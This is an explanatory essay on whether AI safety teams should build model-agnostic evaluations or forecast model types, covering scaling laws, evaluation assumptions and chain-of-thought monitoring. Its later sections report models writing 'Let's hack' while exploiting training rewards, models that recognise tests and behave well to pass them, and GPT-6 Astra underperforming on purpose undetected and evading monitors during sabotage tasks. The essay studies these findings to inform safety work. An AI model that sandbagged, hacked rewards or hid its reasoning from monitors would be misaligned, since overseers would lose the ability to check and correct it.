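# Evaluating AI models of any type or forecasting which types will emerge: what scaling research shows

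## Model types, scaling laws and evaluations

People who prepare for new capabilities in artificial intelligence (AI) usually work in small teams at AI developers, government institutes and research groups. A team of half a dozen has to decide whether to first build tests of what an AI system can do and run them on whatever model arrives next, or to study which kinds of model are coming and try to predict what they will be able to do.

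Good tests take a lot of time and work. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of trials that measured whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, helped people to plan biological attacks. Researchers needed almost a year after the model's release to design and run the trials, and the groups involved spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking, lose their value faster than anyone replaces them. It describes the work on this problem as fragmented and short of resources.

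The obstacle to forecasting is that outsiders know little about how developers build the leading models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) divides recent progress into only two components because too little is public to separate the effects of data, training algorithms and network design.

### Four levels of detail

A forecast about future models can be coarse or fine, and leaving the level unstated causes much confusion. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and describes the two finest levels in separate sections. The section on "model architecture" covers how many layers the network has and how information passes between them. The section on the "training regime" covers the data, which was about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, the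 optimisation method, and the schedule of 100,000 steps for the smaller models. Another team could keep the architecture but change the training regime, and would get a model with quite different abilities.

| Level | What it covers | A forecast at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network itself | The leading models of 2030 will still be transformers |
| Training regime | The data, objectives and stages of training | Developers will spend more computation on trial and error with rewards than on next-word prediction |
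| Model type | An architecture together with a training regime | Recurrent networks that learn mainly from rewards will overtake today's language models |
| Paradigm | A broad approach that covers many model types | Learning from data with large amounts of computation will keep beating hand-written rules |

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides the history of language processing into a symbolic paradigm of hand-written rules, a statistical one of word counts in large collections of text, and a neural one that took over after about 2010. Under this division, every model discussed below belongs to the same paradigm, but other writers use the word for much smaller steps.

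*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, draws AI methods as an evolutionary tree and compares systems by how far back they share an ancestor. Some sceptics hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, needs a new paradigm. According to the essay, Yann LeCun thinks the field went wrong with language models but that AGI may still come from deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, while Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else. Both want a new paradigm, but Marcus's would branch off earlier in the tree.

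### Changes of model type since 2017

Before the transformer, the best systems for translation and similar work were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a text one position at a time, carrying forward a running summary called the hidden state. This makes training slow, since step 500 can't start until step 499 is finished. It also makes long texts difficult because, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, the early words have little influence on the corrections the network receives in training. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrence and relied on attention, an operation that relates every position in a text directly to every other and gives more weight to the relevant ones. After training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, their larger model beat the best earlier results on an English–German translation test by more than 2 points of BLEU, a measure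 of overlap with human translations.

Developers then built larger models. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* attributes many of the gains before GPT-4 to more data, larger models and basic instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on pairs of requests and suitable responses.

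A model that has only learned to predict the next word is awkward to use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) points out that such a model may respond to a question with a list of related questions. Training on human feedback, which became the basis of chatbots in 2022, fixed much of this problem. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, because they are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kind that scores well. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying worked answers.

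From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can often check the answer and the reward no longer has to come from human judgement. Models trained this way write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls them reasoning systems and notes that their performance depends partly on how much computation they get at the time of use. This complicates evaluation, because the same model can score higher on a later test if it is given more computation.

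The most recent step is the agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Van Duijn and colleagues define such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding software that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the work. By this definition, an agent is not necessarily a new type of model, and the same model can be used with a weak harness or a strong one.

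Only the first of these changes replaced the architecture. Developers have since altered the transformer, for instance with "mixture of experts" layers that use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes most leading general-purpose models as transformers. It also finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training after the initial next-word prediction stage and from computation during use, and less from size alone. A team that watched only for a successor to the transformer would have missed most of what changed in the models.

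### Loss, downstream tasks and evaluations

The pretraining loss measures a model's error in pretraining, the initial stage of training, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69; at one quarter, it would be 1.39.

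A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the computation spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as data did not run short. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.85, which lifts the typical probability of the correct token only from about 5.0 to 5.8 per cent. The regularity of the curves is useful because a developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

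The network's proportions had little effect on its loss. In one comparison, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a network with 48 narrower ones. The constants in the formula are less general than its form. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of them depend on how text is split into tokens, and later work has replaced the exact trend they reported.

Users care about downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, and performance on these improves less smoothly with scale than loss does. CSET explains that models with a lower loss generally do better at many tasks, but that performance on a single task can stay near zero and then jump. The usual example is three-digit addition, which small models mostly failed at but models beyond a certain size could do. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it,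 and extrapolating from the smaller models did not predict it. They disagree about how many of these jumps occur because the scoring gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

Factors other than size can also make performance jump. When testers prompted models to work step by step, performance at adding large numbers rose sharply. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget to bring out what a model can do, and poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak.

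In the simplest kind of evaluation, testers give a model some tasks and mark the results. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, regard the score as evidence from which testers infer a capability, not as a direct measurement, and the inference rests on assumptions that testers seldom write down. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. To conclude that it is good at chemistry, testers have to assume that the questions represent the subject, that they did not appear in the training data, and that the elicitation was adequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds problems with all of these in current practice, and uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results and performance in real use.

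A model-agnostic evaluation makes no assumption about the architecture or training regime of the system under test. The way a benchmark marks answers can introduce such an assumption, even though most benchmarks look agnostic because they need only an answer to mark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines a method that predicts a model's capability by having a judge compare transcripts in pairs, with models of known capability as reference points. The predictions carried over well to open models more capable than any of the reference models. They failed in early 2025, when reasoning models appeared, because judges from before that change rated the new models too low. This suggests that a test may need revising when training methods change, even if it works on stronger models.

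### Three forecasts

People tend to conflate three separate forecasts about AI: which model type will lead, how capability will grow within one type, and how some measure of capability will rise regardless of type.

The best-known weakness of the transformer, the leading model type, is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. Attention relates every position to every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) reviews designs that avoid this and reports that, when it was published, no model in the top ten of a widely used public leaderboard was known to use one, even in combination with ordinary attention. These designs had gained ground on phones and other small devices, where memory is limited. A forecast of which type will lead therefore needs to specify the task and the hardware.

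Astral Codex Ten estimates when the next big change will come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting *t* more years. The transformer has led for nine years, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important successor within another nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. The calculation uses no information about AI except one date, so it is more useful as a guard against overconfidence than as a forecast for planning. It also doesn't indicate what the successor would be.

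Some forecasts predict how a given type of model will improve as it grows. Scaling laws show that these forecasts can be precise for pretraining loss, but they can be very imprecise for useful abilities. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful intellectual tasks within three to five years, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways.

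The remaining forecasting method does not consider what is inside the model. The forecaster plots a measure, such as the length of task that AI systems can complete, over several years and extends the line through any changes in model type. Astral Codex Ten argues that this could work even if language models stall, because developers would then try existing alternatives and progress would resume from where it had stopped. This is a conjecture about how laboratories would behave, and it assumes that a suitable alternative already exists and that capability under the new type would rise at about the old rate.

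A forecaster can correctly predict which type of model will lead but misjudge how well it will perform. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions with real money at stake. CSET reports that participants in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would perform on certain tasks by 2022, though their forecasts the following year were much closer. A participant who made this mistake in 2021 could still have correctly expected large transformers trained to predict text to stay in the lead for another year. A team deciding how difficult to make its next test would have needed an accurate forecast of the scores.

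## The arguments for evaluating and for forecasting

The case for putting evaluation first has four premises, which different writers have defended separately:

1. Nobody can reliably predict which model types developers will build.
2. The harm a system might cause depends on what it does, whatever its design.
3. Testers can measure what it does without knowing its architecture or training regime.
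4. The results come early enough for people to act on them.

A team that accepts all four can leave model types to others and spend its time on tests.

### Google DeepMind's assumption about the paradigm

The trouble with the first premise is that a developer can hardly plan its safety work without some idea of what it will be building. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's working assumption, "current paradigm continuation", which is that today's approach to building leading AI systems will remain the main way of increasing capability for the foreseeable future. They assume this partly because they see no feasible way to design protections without at least a basic model of how AI will develop.

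Three ideas define the paradigm: scaling up computation and data is important, learning and search turn these resources into capability, and better algorithms make the process more efficient. Language models fit this definition, and so do the systems that mastered Go by combining deep networks with search. Tools and agent harnesses also count as part of the paradigm. The definition does not require attention or next-word prediction, so a recurrent network trained with enough computation would fit as well as a transformer.

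Shah and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could be false. Progress within the current paradigm could become very slow before AI is capable of severe harm, or a new paradigm could replace it. They make three claims against each possibility.

Shah and colleagues argue against a slowdown. They claim that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past gains, that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until about 2030, and that this growth will keep producing more capable systems. They cite estimates that computation for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these rates multiply effective computation by roughly 11 each year. They consider the claim about past gains strongly supported, but are less certain that future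 growth will produce similar gains.

They argue against a replacement for three reasons: the current paradigm has a first-mover advantage in expertise and investment, continued progress will weaken the incentive to fund alternatives, and no mature alternative looks nearly as promising. They acknowledge that cheaper approaches become more attractive as leading systems get more expensive, which could make a replacement more likely. Their examples of a true alternative are computer emulations of human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning.

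The consequences of being wrong differ a lot between the two cases. If progress stalls, much of DeepMind's safety research becomes less relevant, but there is also less danger. Shah and colleagues write that if another paradigm takes over, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, expects a different kind of algorithm, "brainlike AGI", which *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* describes as a qualitatively different next generation of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* takes up a scenario that people often discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computation takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. One reply is that somebody would already have found such a powerful paradigm if it existed. Byrnes concedes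 that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but gives examples of inventions that people could have made many years earlier, such as the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and wheels on suitcases. These examples show that late discoveries happen, but they are little evidence of how likely one is in a field with as many researchers and as much money as AI.

DeepMind's assumption is weak evidence against the first premise, because it is a forecast about the paradigm, while the premise is about model types. A team could accept all six claims and still not know whether next year's leading model will be an ordinary transformer. Dated predictions about architecture, compared with what developers later built, would be better evidence.

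DeepMind's plan is neutral about architecture in its main assumption, but its treatment of one risk depends on architecture. Shah and colleagues leave aside goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it reasons during use, partly because current architectures sacrifice some capacity for sequential reasoning so that training can run in parallel. They suggest that reasoning powerful enough to cause goal drift may not arise without significant architectural innovation.

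### What a system does and what testers can see

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) supply much of the support for the second premise in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They want developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them harmfully. They use "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and developing new AI systems. Each entry describes something a system could do, without reference to the design of its network.

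Two models can behave the same way during a test for different reasons. One may be safe, while the other may have recognised the test and be behaving well to pass it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations eventually examine how a model produces its behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. Until that is possible, they suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims. Testers don't need to know a model's motives to apply this rule. However, it will lead developers to put strict controls on some models that would have been harmless, and it fails if a model hides what it can do.

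Harm also depends on circumstances outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model might use later models as tools, or that society might be less resilient than expected. The premise would be much weaker if models with similar test results but different internals later caused harm at very different rates.

The third premise sounds easier to defend, since a tester can set a task and mark the result without opening up the network. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind this procedure when the model already exists:

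- The testers have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are valid proxies, so a model that fails them can't succeed at the dangerous task either.
- The testers have brought out the model's full capabilities.

A proxy stops being valid if there is another route to the dangerous result. Suppose testers find that a model can't write a certain kind of malicious program. That is little evidence of safety if the model could persuade an employee to hand over a password.

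Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024) think these assumptions are easier to justify for misuse by people than for AI systems acting on their own. With misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions without safety training and by fine-tuning the model for the harmful task, but Barnett and Thiergart say most of this advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (its parameters). With an autonomous system, testers have to get close to the true limit of what it can do, and it may fail a test only because they didn't bring out its full ability.

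Knowing how a model was trained can also help testers decide what to look for. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Testers who didn't know about the data would have less reason to check for this ability. Researchers could assess the third premise by giving the same model to two groups, one with full details of its training and one without, and comparing the dangerous abilities they find. If the informed group found many more, model-agnostic testing would be missing something important.

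### Warnings from weaker models

The fourth premise holds only if testers can predict a dangerous capability before a model fully has it. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers' safety plans try to do this. Evaluators work out how future systems could cause harm, identify precursor capabilities that should appear first, and design tasks to test for them. If a model shows the precursors, the developer stops development or deployment until it has adequate precautions in place.

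Barnett and Thiergart distinguish three scenarios in their other paper. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for a developer that tests its model after 8, 16 and 32 units of training computation.

| Scenario | Precursor appears at | Dangerous capability appears at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in time | 10 units | 30 units | The test at 16 finds the precursor well before the danger |
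| Tests too infrequent | 10 units | 14 units | The test at 16 finds both, too late |
| No warning | 14 units, or never | 14 units | No test can find the precursor first |

More frequent testing helps in the middle case, because a test at 12 units would have found the precursor. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing at regular intervals during a training run for much the same reason. More frequent testing makes no difference in the last case, which could occur if a single improvement produced both capabilities at once. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be.

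Shah and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow fairly gradually, so developers can test their protections and correct them along the way. However, they don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a developer could go through the same increase in computation in far fewer weeks.

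A late evaluation result can still help prevent misuse, because the developer can decide not to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that this isn't enough for a system that might act against its developer, since training it and using it internally could already be dangerous. Records of successive models would help test the premise if they showed the order in which capabilities appeared and how much computation separated them.

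### The case for forecasting

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Defences need lead time.
2. A test covers only a model that exists.
3. Some safety methods work only on some model types.
4. Useful forecasts are possible.

The need for lead time is clearest for defences outside the developer's control. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers have access to models that can exploit them. This work involves many organisations and has to start before the dangerous model is available. For its own protections, DeepMind proposes to schedule preparations using forecasts of when a model will reach a danger threshold.

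An alternative is to prepare defences that a developer can put in place quickly. Shah and colleagues also favour this. They want an "anytime" approach, mostly using measures that are easy to add to current methods of building models, because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. A developer can also hold a model back until defences are ready, but this does nothing about a competitor with a similar model, and security against theft has to be in place before there is anything worth stealing. If developers recorded when they first saw a warning and when the defence was ready, past cases could help to show how much lead time a defence needs.

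The second premise is close to a truism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of predicting a model's abilities, "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us" (quoted in Barnett and Thiergart). Critics of the premise can reply that a good test remains useful for later models. Shevlane and colleagues want tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that the same test can track progress towards a danger threshold and still be useful for stronger models. They also recommend that, before a big training run, developers study earlier and smaller models and try to forecast the run's results.

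This recommendation shows how much evaluation and forecasting overlap. A team may be able to reuse its tasks on the next model, but it has to extrapolate from existing scores to predict how that model will do. Shevlane and colleagues warn that extrapolation becomes much harder when a capability emerges only at larger scale. A team could check its extrapolations by predicting a new model's results from its predecessors' before testing it, then measuring the errors.

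### Safety methods that depend on model type

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations (the values it computes as it runs) to understand how it produces its behaviour. Tools fitted to one network usually need refitting for another, and a new architecture may lack the parts that a tool examines. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) think that reliable interpretability tools for overseeing AI agents will require further research breakthroughs.

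Korbak and colleagues focus more on a method that already works to some extent. An automated monitor reads a reasoning model's chain of thought (the intermediate steps it writes out) and flags signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards have sometimes written explicit statements such as "Let's hack".

The method works partly because of how transformers process information. While a transformer produces a token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. To feed a result from a late layer back into an early one, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the text. Training also helps, because models trained on large amounts of human writing tend to use words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues caution that a model may still do some harmful reasoning that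 doesn't appear in the text, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning.

Changes to a model's training or architecture could weaken the method. With more reinforcement learning, the chain of thought could drift from ordinary English. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the text may become a less faithful record of how it reached its decision. Some new architectures let a model reason at length in its internal numbers, so it might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

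Other researchers also treated the method as temporary. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that readable reasoning might not survive changes in training or architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines using the method to argue that a system is safe, and concludes that leading AI systems "have to keep looking like LLMs" (large language models), with reasoning that a monitor can follow. Such a safety argument includes a forecast about which type of model will be built.

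The issue became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, describes its use of recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, in which information passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Studies have found that this design can match the performance of a standard transformer with 50 to 90 per cent less computation. It also gives the model more room to reason between written tokens and adds sequential computation, which Shah and colleagues had described as limited in current architectures.

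Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, responded that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes. According to Kahn, several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

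OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and in other tests it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's safety documentation, which calls the drop in monitorability "substantial". The decline seems to have continued. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring even better in some tests.

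These results don't show that looping caused the decline, because the models also differ in other ways. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping hides the chain of thought at all. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* suggests more cautiously that longer thinking before each token may leave a sparser record for a human to follow. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how often a monitor catches each one misbehaving.

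Developers choose their own architectures, so they could avoid those on which their safety methods don't work. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to proceed with a new architecture. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes inexpensive measures of whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text covers the steps that led to the answer. Such tests are a form of evaluation, and OpenAI's tests detected the problem.

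But OpenAI had already trained the model by the time they detected it. The company concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, which will take time to develop. Researchers who had expected looped designs could have started on them earlier. The third premise is therefore the best reason to forecast model types in particular, since a forecast of scores would not have shown that a safety method was about to weaken.

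### How good a forecast needs to be

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) was an early proposal to combine evaluation with forecasting. Brundage considered existing evaluation research static because it measured systems' performance at one point without explaining how the field had got there or where it was going. He proposed a model of progress with individual tasks at the bottom, broader abilities such as vision or language in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. The model would also include inputs such as hardware and research effort, and would give less credit for results that took a lot of human work to adapt the system to the task.

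Brundage drew some encouragement from forecasts of other technologies. Short-term forecasts had generally done better than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones. In AI, predictions based on explicit models had generally done better than intuition. All of this concerns how well systems will perform. A forecaster could predict performance successfully without being able to predict model types, so the first premise of the case for evaluation and the last premise of the case for forecasting can both be true.

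Barnett and Thiergart are much more doubtful. They identify seven assumptions that must hold before anyone can use tests of current models to draw conclusions about future ones.

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way in which the next models could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable for misuse in time, but not for autonomous systems |
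| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities | As difficult as for existing models |
| Dangerous capabilities can't develop without the precursors | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
| Evaluators fully bring out the precursor capabilities | As difficult as for existing models |
| The gap in computation between precursor and danger is large enough | Nobody can robustly justify this |
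| Evaluators track everything that increases capability, including changes in architecture, data and training | Perhaps feasible, especially if developers have to report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record exists, and new algorithms could upset the forecasts |

They are most hopeful about tracking what goes into new models. It is easier to learn from developers that they have changed an architecture than to predict the change years ahead, and even a few months' notice would give evaluators time to check whether their tests and monitors still work.

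Barnett and Thiergart set a high standard because they ask whether a developer can use evaluations to argue that its AI is safe. They want regulators to halt development if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind such an argument. A team deciding how difficult to make its next test can tolerate much larger errors, since a bad forecast would only waste some work. Forecasters could publish predictions before each new model and score them afterwards to show which of these purposes the predictions are accurate enough for. Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may become dangerous within a few generations, which would leave little time to build up a record.

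## Training experiments on architecture

One assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list is that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including changes in architecture. Researchers can measure how much such a change matters by training networks of different designs and comparing how their losses fall with scale. But *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that researchers usually hold the architecture and training data fixed when they fit a scaling law, although the fitted numbers and even the form of the equation may depend on the architecture.

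### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit.

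- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so it is above zero.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size. A larger α means that this loss shrinks faster as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the training data reduces the data term by about 18 per cent.

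DeepMind tested the law against its model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The law implied that a smaller network trained on more data would do better for a similar amount of computation, so the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or about 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The table applies the law to both models, first with the published constants and then with a later correction. Each entry is rounded separately.

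| Constants | Model | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Published | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Corrected | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Corrected | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

With the published constants, Chinchilla's smaller network adds about 0.03 to its loss, but the extra data subtracts about 0.09. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

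In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit using 240 data points read off a published graph. They found that the published constants described the data badly, for two reasons. The fitting software had stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors instead of summing them, which one of its lead authors confirmed. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

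Chinchilla still comes out ahead, but by 0.026 instead of 0.057. The correction has a larger effect on how a developer should split its computing budget between network size and data. Making a network 1 per cent larger and its dataset 1 per cent smaller leaves the computation about the same. At the best split, the gain from the larger network equals the loss from the smaller dataset, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. With the corrected constants, both products are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the model was almost exactly the right size. The published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which wrongly suggests that it needed much more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit and about 20 under the corrected one, which is the ratio Chinchilla had.

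*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a general rule that this ratio grows in proportion to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). Since α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes as models grow.

The formula is better at choosing this ratio than at predicting the loss of a much larger model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fitted all of Hoffmann's data well, but that its predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs being predicted. The usual fitting procedure also involves some guesswork. It tries 4,500 combinations of starting values, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the limits and spacing of this grid as entirely heuristic.

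### Why two teams found different laws

Two years before Hoffmann's work, Kaplan and colleagues had also studied transformers. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the network about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Developers followed the earlier advice for GPT-3, Gopher and several other models, and so built networks that were too large for the data they used.

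Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended while their learning rates were still high and looked worse than they should have.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small network. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's Chinchilla study with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got a result close to Kaplan's.

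Porian, Wortsman and colleagues settled much of the question in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the setup step by step. The exponent in the table describes how quickly the best network size grows with computation. At 0.5, size and data grow at the same rate, and at higher values most of the extra computation goes into size.

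| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Computation in the last layer also counted | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. In Kaplan's setup, it lasted so long that small models could reach their ideal amount of data before it ended. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate schedule, but it made little difference.

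Both teams trained transformers. If counting and tuning can move the exponent from 0.84 to 0.50 within one architecture, a similar difference between two architectures is weak evidence about their designs unless each was suitably tuned.

### Recurrent networks, convolutions and Mamba

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the hidden state keeps. They used the same data and the same 1,024-token passages as for the transformers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well, which fits the known weakness of recurrent networks with long texts.

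In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten architectures using more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained all the models on the same text for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on tests of language understanding. The best architecture changed with scale. For example, the Evolved Transformer, which came out of an automated search for better designs, scored slightly higher than the standard transformer on two sets of tests at the smallest size. At the largest size it scored lower on both, with 87.0 against 87.8 on one and 78.3 against 81.5 on the other.

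Going from the "base" size to the "large" size improved the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute, by 2.7 per cent at predicting text, compared with 8.4 per cent for the standard transformer. Overall, the standard transformer gained the most from scale, but other designs beat it at some compute budgets, so a team that tested only small models could easily have chosen the wrong design.

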